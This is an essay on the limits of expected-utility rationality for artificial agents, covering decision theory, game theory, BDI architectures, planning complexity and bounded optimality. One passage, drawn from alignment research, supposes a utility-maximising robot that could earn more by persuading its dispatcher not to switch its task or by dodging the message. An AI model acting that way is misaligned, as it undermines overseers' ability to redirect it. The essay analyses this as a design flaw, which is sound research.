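# The limits of economic rationality as a model of artificial agents

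## What does economic rationality require of an agent?

An economically rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Most economic models of people, firms and governments assume that they choose this way. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. Economists usually use the word for a person or a firm, and computer scientists use it for a program. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers more. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted this framework from economics, partly to predict what programs will do and partly as a goal for designing them.

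Economic rationality differs from what people ordinarily mean by "rational". An agent can fully meet the economic standard even if its only aim is to own as much string as possible, and a thoughtful person may fail it because they cannot rank two careers.

### From preferences to numbers

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the model its foundation without assuming any utilities at the start. They considered an agent that compares lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They then worked out four axioms that the agent's preferences must satisfy for a utility function to represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out these axioms in modern form. Below, A ≼ B means that the agent likes B at least as much as A.

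Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. This requirement is stronger than it looks, since it isn't obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Some economists avoid the problem by defining preference as whatever the agent chooses. Completeness then holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something.

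Transitivity requires that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C, which rules out circular preferences. The usual argument for it is the "money pump", a series of trades that would take all the money of an agent with such preferences.

Continuity requires that if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. So no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many people object to this when A is death and C is a gain of ten dollars. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

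Independence requires that a component shared by two lotteries not affect the agent's preference between them. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery between B and a third option C is at least as good as a lottery between A and C with the same odds. An agent that prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by

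EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … ,

where the O's are the possible outcomes of lottery L and the p's their probabilities. The result is about description. Choices that obey the axioms *can be described as* maximising expected utility, and nothing in the theorem requires the agent to store u anywhere or to calculate with it.

The lotteries also let us measure u. Suppose an agent likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. We offer it a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at three quarters, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because any function au + b with a > 0 represents the same preferences equally well. Utilities therefore have no absolute size. Without some further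 assumption, we can't add or compare the utilities of different agents, which matters a good deal when two agents are trying to divide something fairly.

Suppose an agent can choose between 40 for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. If its utility is linear in money, u(x) = x, the certain sum has a utility of 40 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the agent gambles. If its utility is the square root of money, the certain sum has a utility of √40, about 6.3, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent takes the 40. It would take any certain sum above 25 over the gamble, because √25 = 5. Economists call such an agent risk-averse. Both agents are rational, and both prefer more money to less when the sums are certain. We can therefore predict rather little about what a rational agent will do until we know its utility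 function.

Some patterns of choice fit no utility function at all. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s. In one version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many now go for the larger prize. For a maximiser of expected utility the first choice implies

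0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0),

once we strike out the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options contain. The second choice implies the same inequality with the sign reversed. People who choose this way violate independence, and many of them, shown the conflict, see nothing wrong with their choices. Decision theorists have never agreed on whether to blame the people or the axiom.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known odds, which most real decisions lack. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended their approach to agents that must supply their own probabilities. He proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy a longer list of axioms, we can derive both a utility function and a set of degrees of belief from them, and describe the agent as maximising expected utility given those beliefs. The axioms require the beliefs to be consistent with one another, but not to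 be well founded.

### When the outcome depends on another agent

When an agent faces another agent rather than chance alone, the best action for each may depend on what the other does. Game theory therefore looks for stable sets of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined the idea and proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided that players may randomise. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) offers a simple test, which is whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment.

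Stability is one virtue of an outcome and efficiency is another. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard demonstration that the two can come apart. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing the other's move. With the payoffs in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

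| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for Row either way, and the same is true for Column, so two rational players defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the same argument holds whenever the temptation to defect alone (5) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the lone cooperator's payoff (0).

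The prisoner's dilemma began as a challenge to Nash's idea of equilibrium. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times to see whether they would settle on the equilibrium. According to Holt and Roth, players in that experiment and in countless later ones have often cooperated, at least to some degree. Holt and Roth think the equilibrium is still informative even where it predicts badly, because it shows that cooperation is hard to sustain when each player always has a reason to stop cooperating.

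### Four claims in one phrase

An economist who calls an agent rational may be making any of four claims, and arguments for one often don't support the others.

The weakest is that the agent has consistent preferences. This is what the axioms describe, and all that the representation theorem needs.

A stronger claim is that the agent maximises perfectly, always finding the best action available to it. A chess program may consistently prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, yet be unable to work out which move leads to a win. The theorem leaves out this difficulty because it assumes the agent already knows which lottery each option amounts to. In practice, a person or program has to work that out with limited time and memory, a constraint that Herbert Simon's notion of bounded rationality takes into account.

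Sen (1977), in *Rational fools*, criticized the "definitional egoism" that is presented as a theory of rational choice. If we count whatever an agent consistently chooses as its own interest, he argued, every consistent agent is an egoist by definition, and we learn nothing about its motives. It is easy to make the same mistake about artificial agents. In a panel report by Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues (1998), *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that decision theory, correctly understood, is an "empty shell" that does not specify what an agent wants. A designer can make an agent altruistic or concerned for a group, and it will be no less rational by its own standards, though it may be less competitive. He mainly blamed economists and game theorists for introducing assumptions about profit and selfishness along with the mathematics.

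I think of the table above as the place where this is easiest to check.

If the numbers are points in a contest and each player values the other's points as much as its own, then mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each player, mutual defection is worth 2, and an outcome where only one player cooperates is worth 5. Cooperation is now the better move whatever the other player does, and both players are still maximising utility.

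The remaining claim is about what agents know of each other. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists standardly assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, but not every result needs this assumption. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't, since a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defection is better. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed that Nash equilibrium doesn't require it either. If two players know the game, know that the other is rational and know what the other expects, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, the expectations must be common knowledge and the players must have started from the same probabilities, but their rationality still need not be common knowledge. For games in which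 players move in turn and see every earlier move, however, Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that common knowledge of rationality guarantees the backward induction outcome, which one finds by solving the game from its last move to its first, assuming best play at each step.

### Why artificial intelligence adopted the model

By the mid-1990s, economic ideas had spread through several branches of AI. In *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (1995), the computer scientist Michael Wellman tried to explain why they belonged there. He identified three premises that economists bring to any problem and argued that AI researchers were coming to share them.

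One of Wellman's claims is that the basic problem is allocating resources. Any program that does one thing uses time or attention that it could have used for another. Wellman conceded that this is close to a tautology, but he thought it was useful because it forces designers to represent trade-offs. The planning programs of the day handled trade-offs poorly and needed to be extended to deal with uncertainty and with goals that can be achieved to different degrees.

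Wellman used the term "rationality abstraction" for the practice of predicting behaviour by assuming that an agent does what best serves its preferences, given its knowledge and capabilities. AI already had a version of this in Allen Newell's 1982 proposal to describe machines at the "knowledge level", where an observer ignores a machine's circuits and code and predicts its actions from the knowledge and goals attributed to it. For Wellman, rationality in this sense meant coherence between knowledge, goals and actions. This is the consistency claim, which does not require an agent to be selfish.

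The third premise is that one must consider how to spread decisions among separate agents. People have no choice about this, since their computing power is divided among separate brains that communicate through slow and unreliable channels. Wellman admitted that the case is less straightforward for programs, which can often communicate directly and which a designer can arrange at will. But software was becoming more distributed, and different parties would own different agents. Economists had already developed mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested agents reach a socially desirable result. Where no designer controls the rules, software agents would still have to deal with the market, because strangers in our society usually do business that way.

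Twenty years later, Wellman extended the argument with David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) described AI as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, and called this synthetic agent *machina economicus*. Psychologists and behavioural economists had documented for decades how badly real people fit the theory. Parkes and Wellman suggested that machines might fit it better, and that economists' theories of how to design institutions might therefore be more relevant to artificial agents than to people.

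Parkes gave an example in the Harvard SEAS interview *The unintended consequences of rationality*. The revelation principle, a result in economics, lets a market designer consider only rules under which each participant does best by reporting its utility function truthfully. Such rules are rare in human societies, but Parkes saw a working version in internet advertising, where advertisers report their budgets and goals to a search engine and algorithms do the rest.

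The argument assumes, as its proponents acknowledged, that AI succeeds in building rational agents, or comes close enough for the description to be useful. Parkes did not expect full success. At some point, he said in the same interview, designers reach an "intractability limit", where problems are too hard for anyone to solve optimally. A machine free of human moods may therefore still be unable to compute its best move. His example of success was narrow. Researchers had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, but only after decades of work. He thought perfect rationality was out of reach in many complex real settings and would almost certainly remain so, and he concluded that *machina economicus* may need economic theories of its own.

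Parkes and Wellman were writing about programs that pursue specified goals. Many agents now in use are instead built on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to predict and produce more of it. A language-model agent is such a model set up to act for someone, for example by haggling over a price by email or choosing "cooperate" or "defect" in a game. Its developers shape its behaviour through further training, and its user tells it what to aim for in ordinary words. No one has to write down a utility function, so experiments are needed to test whether its choices fit one.

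## Is maximising utility the same as pursuing goals?

An agent whose choices fit a utility function isn't necessarily pursuing utility. Castelfranchi worried that designers of artificial agents would miss this distinction. In 1998, he and his colleague Rosaria Conte published a critique, *Limits of economic and strategic rationality for agents and MA systems* ("MA" means multi-agent). In the panel report by Binmore and colleagues from the same year, he explained how he thought rationality relates to motives.

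Castelfranchi saw decision theory as an "empty shell" and called this the instrumentalist view of rationality. On the rival, substantialist view, being rational includes having particular motives. He complained that everyone claims to find this distinction obvious and then ignores it.

Utility can also be confused with a motive. A robot may have one motive to deliver parcels and another to keep its battery charged. Utility is part of the mechanism for choosing between them, and Castelfranchi denied that it is a third motive. This is consistent with the representation theorem, and the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, also treats utility as a device for representing preferences. According to the computer scientists Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, decision theory has been very successful as a tool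 of analysis but was "never intended for implementation". Castelfranchi therefore objects less to the theory than to building an agent by writing down a utility function and having the program maximise it.

### A robot with a spare hour

Suppose an office delivery robot has an hour before its next round and still has one parcel on board because the recipient was out. She has just come back. The robot could try her again, recharge, or hand out leaflets for the café downstairs. Its designer values these options at 6, 3 and 8, respectively.

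Castelfranchi described two ways to build such an agent. One kind of agent starts from its resources, here an hour and some battery charge, and works out how to get the most utility from them. It considers every goal it knows of and treats goals that yield equal utility as interchangeable. A robot of this kind hands out leaflets. The other kind starts from its currently active goals and searches for ways to achieve as many of them as possible. The recipient's return has activated the goal of delivering her parcel, and nothing has activated the goal of distributing leaflets, so a robot of this kind heads for the fifth floor.

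The robots may behave differently even when they start out doing the same thing. If the value of the parcel rises to 9, both set off with it, but they find the main lift out of order. The first robot goes back to its list of activities, where leaflets now come top. The second still has a parcel to deliver, so it looks for the goods lift, or for someone on their way up who will take the parcel. A perfect maximiser would have had the goods lift among its options from the beginning, and would have used it if the trip was worth the trouble. A real program needs some way to find its options, and the first robot takes them from its list while the second searches for ways to deliver the parcel.

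The two robots also respond differently to a better offer. If the café pays enough, the first robot will leave the parcel undelivered for good. For the second robot, leaflets are no substitute for the parcel, because its goals are not fungible, meaning that achieving one doesn't make up for abandoning another. The drawback is that the second robot would never consider even an offer of a hundred times the usual rate, unless its designer had made large offers one of the things that activate a goal.

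In *Artificial social intelligence*, Conte (1999) applied the point to software assistants, citing her 1998 paper with Castelfranchi. A useful assistant goes beyond explicit requests, so it has to judge which of its user's goals should prevail. Conte doubted that a careful calculation of the user's utility would be enough. People reorder their preferences when they get new information, they form new goals, and they sometimes won't give up one goal for another even when the second offers more benefit for its cost.

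Castelfranchi wanted the situation to select an agent's information and inferences as well as its goals, so that the agent uses only what is pertinent to its present context. He thought this restriction was usually adaptive and efficient, and he distinguished it from Simon's bounded rationality, which concerns cognitive limits and imperfect knowledge.

The two are harder to separate than he suggests. Suppose the second robot's computer took no time or resources to run. If the robot had been ignoring the leaflets only because surveying every possible activity takes time, it would start to consider them, and its narrow focus was one of Simon's limits after all. If it still ignored them, computation was never the reason. The appeal to efficiency supports only the first reading, since there is little to gain from ignoring options when considering them takes no time or resources. The claim that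 goals aren't fungible supports the second, because it concerns what the robot is trying to bring about, which a faster computer wouldn't change.

### Intentions as commitments

An agent with several active goals can waste its time deciding among them. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people avoid this by forming intentions, which are commitments to act, distinct from both beliefs and desires. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this account into a design for artificial agents. Such programs are called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents.

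The problem they addressed is that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely something is to change and undermine its assumptions. Their solution was to have existing plans limit what the agent thinks about. Plans are partial, so an agent may decide to buy a book and leave open which route to take to the shop and how to pay. The program's means-end reasoner generates ways to fill such gaps, and another component generates options in response to changes in the environment. A filter then discards any option that is incompatible with the agent's plans, and the agent weighs up only the rest. The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than the weighing. Once the delivery robot intends to reach the fifth floor by noon, it has to think about lifts, and it can disregard any leaflet round that would make it late.

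An agent that never reconsidered its plans would be dangerous, so the design includes an override that lets it consider some options incompatible with them. Bratman and colleagues illustrated this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. On one visit, Rosie expects to replace the picture tube in a faulty display but finds that someone has simply turned the contrast down. Reconsidering is obviously worthwhile. On another, the old tube turns out to be repairable, and after a complicated comparison Rosie decides that repair is slightly better than replacement. The comparison took more time than the improvement was worth. On a third, Rosie knowingly passes over a spare tube that is slightly better than the one it brought. Bratman and colleagues see no fault in the design if comparing the tubes would have displaced important work. They also held that no design can get every such case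 right, because making an agent less ready to reconsider reduces wasted deliberation but increases missed opportunities.

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines commitment precisely by specifying when an agent may give up a goal. An agent keeps a persistent goal until it has achieved it, knows it to be impossible, or no longer has the reason that made it relevant. Suppose a robot is delivering a parcel when a café doubles the rate it offers for other work. A utility maximiser that keeps recalculating might abandon the delivery, but an agent with a persistent goal of delivering the parcel would carry on, because a better offer is not one of the conditions for giving up the goal.

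BDI agents can still be maximisers. As Cariani points out, Bratman's architecture leaves open how the agent weighs the options that get through the filter, and it could do so by expected value. It would then be maximising over a small set of options. An agent that could compute everything wouldn't need to narrow its options. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, defended game theory on these grounds, arguing that the concept of a strategy already covers the plans and intentions of ideal agents. Plans have a separate role in agents with limited powers, for which constructing the decision problem is as important as solving it.

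Experiments in Tileworld fit this division of labour. Tileworld is a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by filling holes, and new holes appear as it works. Its inventors meant it as an abstract model of an office delivery robot. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared agents that reconsidered their task at every tick of the clock, at longer intervals, or only after finishing it. By Cariani's account, agents that finished their task before reconsidering did better when the world changed slowly, and those that reconsidered at every tick did best when it changed very fast.

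Researchers have also used Tileworld to compare BDI agents with agents that use a full decision-theoretic method, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the probability that each action will lead from one state to another and the reward at each step. Solving it produces a policy, which gives the action to take in every state. In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons found that the MDP agent consistently outperformed the BDI agent in small worlds, but not in worlds too large to solve exactly. So the case for commitment seems strongest when an agent can't compute an exact solution, roughly as one would expect from Roy's argument.

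### Can any goal be written as a utility function?

An economist may feel that the dispute is only about notation, because some utility function makes the parcel robot's behaviour optimal whatever it does. One such function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of actions the robot performed and 0 to every other sequence. Simari and Parsons's *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* offers a more substantial connection by showing how to translate intentions into MDP policies and back.

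Any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of an "agent" that does nothing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that values apples above oranges explains the purchases, but so does one that assigns 1 to exactly that shopping trip, and the two imply very different predictions about what the person will buy tomorrow. Predicting behaviour therefore requires restricting which functions are allowed, and much of the prediction then comes from that restriction.

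If "utility function" means the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides, the reply isn't true of every goal structure. Take a robot that gives absolute priority to not injuring anyone and otherwise prefers delivering a parcel to delivering nothing. Its preferences violate the theorem's continuity axiom, because no probability p makes it indifferent between delivering nothing for certain and a gamble that brings an injury with probability p and a delivery otherwise. At p = 0 the gamble is a certain delivery and the robot prefers it, but at any p above 0 the robot refuses. This gives a precise meaning to Conte's remark about goals that can't be exchanged. It also shows why a designer might not want such goals, since every trip down a corridor carries some small risk of injury and this robot would never leave its dock. To make the robot move, the designer has to accept some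 rate of exchange between deliveries and risk. If its preferences then satisfy all four of the theorem's axioms, it has a utility function.

The economist is probably right, then, that a utility function can reproduce the choices of many robots that people would want to build. But a designer also needs to know that the parcel matters because someone is waiting for it, and that the robot should forget about it if she cancels the order. A specification that contains only a 9 for the parcel and an 8 for the leaflets includes neither fact. *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (Castelfranchi, 2022) returns to a related distinction. It separates goals, which an agent represents and which drive its behaviour, from mere functions, which are ends that behaviour serves without the agent representing them. A utility function that an observer has fitted from outside is no evidence of a goal in this sense.

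Reducing value to a single number also makes it harder for an agent to stay committed to a plan. Early Tileworld programs decided whether to reconsider by comparing the scores of two holes, which the agent could see without any computation. Cariani objects to generalising this into a comparison of two plans' overall desirability. Working out overall desirability is most of deliberation, he argues, so the filter would take nearly as much computation as the reasoning it is supposed to save. He proposes that an agent reconsider when an incompatible option is sufficiently valuable on some one dimension, which the agent can check with almost no computation. A program can follow that rule only if it has kept the dimensions separate instead of combining them into one number.

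### From describing an agent to building one

Rewriting a goal as a utility function is harmless as long as the function only describes. Once a program maximises it, the behaviour may change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this argument about AI systems that people use for many different tasks. The natural way to give such a system different goals at different times is a reward R(s, c) that depends on both the state s and the context c, where the context might be the user's current instruction. A system that cares about reward across contexts then has the utility function

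U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

Say the delivery robot earns 10 an hour in parcel mode and 4 an hour in leaflet mode, and the dispatcher plans to switch it from parcels to leaflets halfway through an eight-hour day. If it accepts the switch, it earns 4 × 10 + 4 × 4 = 56. If it talks the dispatcher out of the switch, or avoids receiving the message, it earns 80. Within each mode it behaves as the designer intended. But maximising the day's total also gives it a reason to interfere with the choice of mode, because staying in parcel mode earns it 24 more, and the designer never meant it to have a goal about which mode it is in.

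Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose leaving out some of the agent's preferences. The agent would rank all the ways to spend any given schedule of contexts, but would have no preference between outcomes that belong to different schedules. The robot would still prefer a good morning of parcels to a bad one, but it would have no preference between a day with the switch and a day without, and so no reliable tendency to prevent the switch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how to engineer this at scale. They also accept that a conventional maximiser might be made safe in other ways, such as keeping it uncertain about which utility function it should maximise, or carefully balancing the utilities of different contexts.

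Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the broader assumption that preferences are the right starting point for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. They argue that AI researchers use "reward" to mean what is desirable in itself, what is useful as a step towards something else, a signal that helps a system learn, and a goal. Other formalisms keep some of these apart, for instance by writing a goal as a logical condition and an intention as a partial plan. Rewards that depend only on the present state also can't easily express a desire to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. Defenders of reward can answer that the designer should include the relevant history in the state, or define utility over whole histories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions over histories can express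 such desires, but the same flexibility also allows a function that rewards one exact shopping trip.

Castelfranchi thought decision theory should not specify an agent's ends, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this omission as a serious gap. They use Max Weber's distinction between instrumental rationality and value rationality to argue that expected utility theory covers how an agent can satisfy its preferences but gives almost no guidance on which preferences are worth having. They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, so an AI assistant that learns only the preferences will lack a basis for extending them to new cases.

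A decision theorist could fairly reply that decision theory isn't meant to supply ends, just as arithmetic isn't meant to tell us what to count. But a designer must then get the ends from somewhere else. For narrow tasks, that may not be difficult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single scale of reward can be adequate for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They think it fails for an assistant meant to help one person across many parts of life, because that person's preferences will change and may never form a complete ranking.

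## Why can no real agent compute its best action?

Once a designer has decided what an agent should aim for, the agent still has to work out what to do in time to do it. Expected utility theory assumes this work is already done. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found no evidence that people carry out the theory's calculations in choices that are at all complex. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing power people and other organisms actually have. By 1957 he was calling it "bounded rationality", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

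### Search that stops

In Simon's simplest proposal, an agent treats an outcome as satisfactory if it reaches the agent's aspiration level. The agent examines its options one at a time and takes the first with a satisfactory outcome, a procedure Simon later named satisficing.

One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. This rule counts both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory, even though $25,000 is better. Simon replied to this objection that a seller often has to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives, so the two may never be available together.

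A seller who knows enough about future offers can choose the best aspiration level. Suppose one buyer a day offers $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000 with equal probability, and the house must be sold by the third day. On the third day the seller accepts any offer, which is worth $15,000 on average. The seller should therefore refuse $10,000 on the second day, which makes the expected price from then on about $16,700. So on the first day the seller should accept only $20,000. Simon derived the general rule that each day's acceptance price should equal the expected price from waiting. But the calculation needs almost complete information about future offers. Simon suggested that a seller without that information starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price until an offer meets it, which requires no probability calculations.

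Looking for a good option instead of the best one can greatly reduce the search. In the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When Simon looked for a good move in two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. This works only if clearly winning positions are common enough to find. Where they are rare, the player has to search longer or accept a less favorable position. Simon expected aspirations to fall when satisfactory options were hard to find and to rise when they were easy to find.

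### How hard is planning?

Simon based his claims about human limits on common experience. Computer scientists have since shown that much of the difficulty of choosing the best action lies in the problems themselves, so faster hardware only postpones it. Their results concern Markov decision processes, the planning problems that the Tileworld researchers used.

If the agent always sees the current state, it can plan by working backwards from the last step and storing the best achievable value for each state. When the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K, this takes on the order of K⁴ operations, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026), so doubling K multiplies the work by 16. Problems that can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size form the class P, which computer scientists treat as tractable. *The Complexity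 of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning with full observation is among the hardest problems in P, so spreading the work over many processors probably wouldn't speed it up dramatically.

"Tractable" slightly overstates the case, because the size of the problem is measured here by the number of states. Thirty yes-or-no facts about an office building already give 2³⁰ states, about a billion. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that, for systems with a very compact description of this kind, finding the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description is provably impossible.

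Now suppose that the delivery robot can't see whether a recipient is at her desk and has to infer it from what it observes. Its choice may depend on everything it has observed so far. With two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, a policy has to give an action for 1,023 different histories, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this sort of planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve using memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes, and "complete" means that no problem in the class is harder. The robot could limit its memory use by exploring its possible histories one branch at a time and reusing the same memory for each, but it would run out of time. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, although nobody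 has proved that every possible method must.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that planning for two robots that share a goal but see different things is NEXP-complete, provided the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly whenever it had a choice. It is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time method can solve this planning problem. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most specialists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

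The jump occurs because a single robot can condense its whole history into a set of probabilities for the possible states and plan its next move from those alone, while two robots with different observations have no such common summary. Each has to allow for what the other would do after every history the other might have had, so they can't solve the problem one branch at a time.

These results still stand. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates the increase in difficulty from PSPACE to NEXP and attributes it to the agents' lack of a common belief. It also notes that finding a Nash equilibrium is a separate hard problem. With no limit on the number of steps, the team problem becomes undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. Finding an exact answer is also undecidable for a single agent with partial observation that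 discounts future rewards, according to *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026).

Guaranteeing a near-optimal answer is often no easier than guaranteeing the best one. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that, for several versions of the problem, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. Some of these results assume that certain complexity classes are different, as most theorists think they are.

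These results describe worst cases, which an agent may never meet. Some restricted problems are also easier. If teammates can't affect each other's movements or observations and each sees its own situation fully, the team problem is only NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so. Even so, practical solvers reach their limits on small problems. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* studies an agent that also doesn't know which of several environments it is in. Its faster algorithm outperformed earlier tools, but the longest problem it solved had seven steps.

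Designers who insist on utility-maximising agents often simplify the world until the agents can function in it. Moss, in *The Cost of Rational Agency*, criticised a simulated market from IBM in which software brokers bought news articles and resold them to software consumers, all maximising expected utility. Every article belonged to exactly one category, no two articles repeated the same information, and all the consumers were alike. The IBM team acknowledged these restrictions but did not say why it had adopted them. Moss thought tractability was surely one reason, and argued that a designer should instead start from the market people want and look for agents that can function in it.

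### When to stop thinking

An agent that can't finish its calculations has to decide when to abandon them. Suppose the delivery robot is planning a route. After t seconds of planning, the quality of its best route is 100(1 − e^(−t/2)), so early seconds improve the route a lot and later ones hardly at all. Each second of delay costs 10. The net value of planning for t seconds is

N(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) − 10t.

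Another moment of planning is worthwhile as long as the improvement to the route outweighs the loss from planning longer. The route improves at a rate of 50e^(−t/2), which falls to 10 when t = 2 ln 5, or about 3.2 seconds.

| Seconds of planning | Quality of route | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39 | 10 | 29 |
| 3.2 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 5.0 | 92 | 50 | 42 |
| 9.2 | 99 | 92 | 7 |

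A robot that plans until its route is 99% as good as possible loses most of the value it could have had. If it plans for more than about 9.9 seconds, it does worse than if it had not planned at all. The best stopping time depends heavily on how much value the robot loses per second of delay. If it loses 1 unit per second, it should plan for 7.8 seconds. If it loses 50 or more, it should set off at once.

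Researchers define the value of a computation as the improvement expected from it minus the loss from the time it takes. Reasoning about which computations to perform is called metareasoning, and it is also computation, so it takes time too. If the robot spends half a second working out that it should plan for 3.2 seconds, its net value falls from 47.8 to 42.8. Working out whether that half second was worth spending would take more time. The robot would have done better with a fixed rule of planning for three seconds, which nets 47.7 without any time spent deciding how long to plan. But it can't establish that by reasoning on the spot without losing time to the reasoning.

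### Choosing a program instead of an action

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed to end this regress by changing what the designer optimises. They compared four notions of rationality that AI research might adopt as its goal.

A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant. Computation takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at the action that would have been best when it began deliberating. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of computation and action for each decision, which a robot attempts when it calculates when to stop deliberating. Russell and Subramanian objected that the metalevel problem is often harder than the original one. They chose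 bounded optimality, which requires the agent's program to do at least as well as any other program its machine can run.

To state this formally, let an agent function f give an action for every history of observations, and let V(f, **E**) be the expected utility of behaving that way in a set of environments **E** with given probabilities. Perfect rationality requires

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**),

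where f ranges over all functions, including those that no machine could compute in time. Now take a particular machine M, and let L_M be the finite set of programs it can run. Write V(l, M, **E**) for the expected utility of running program l on M. A bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, **E**).

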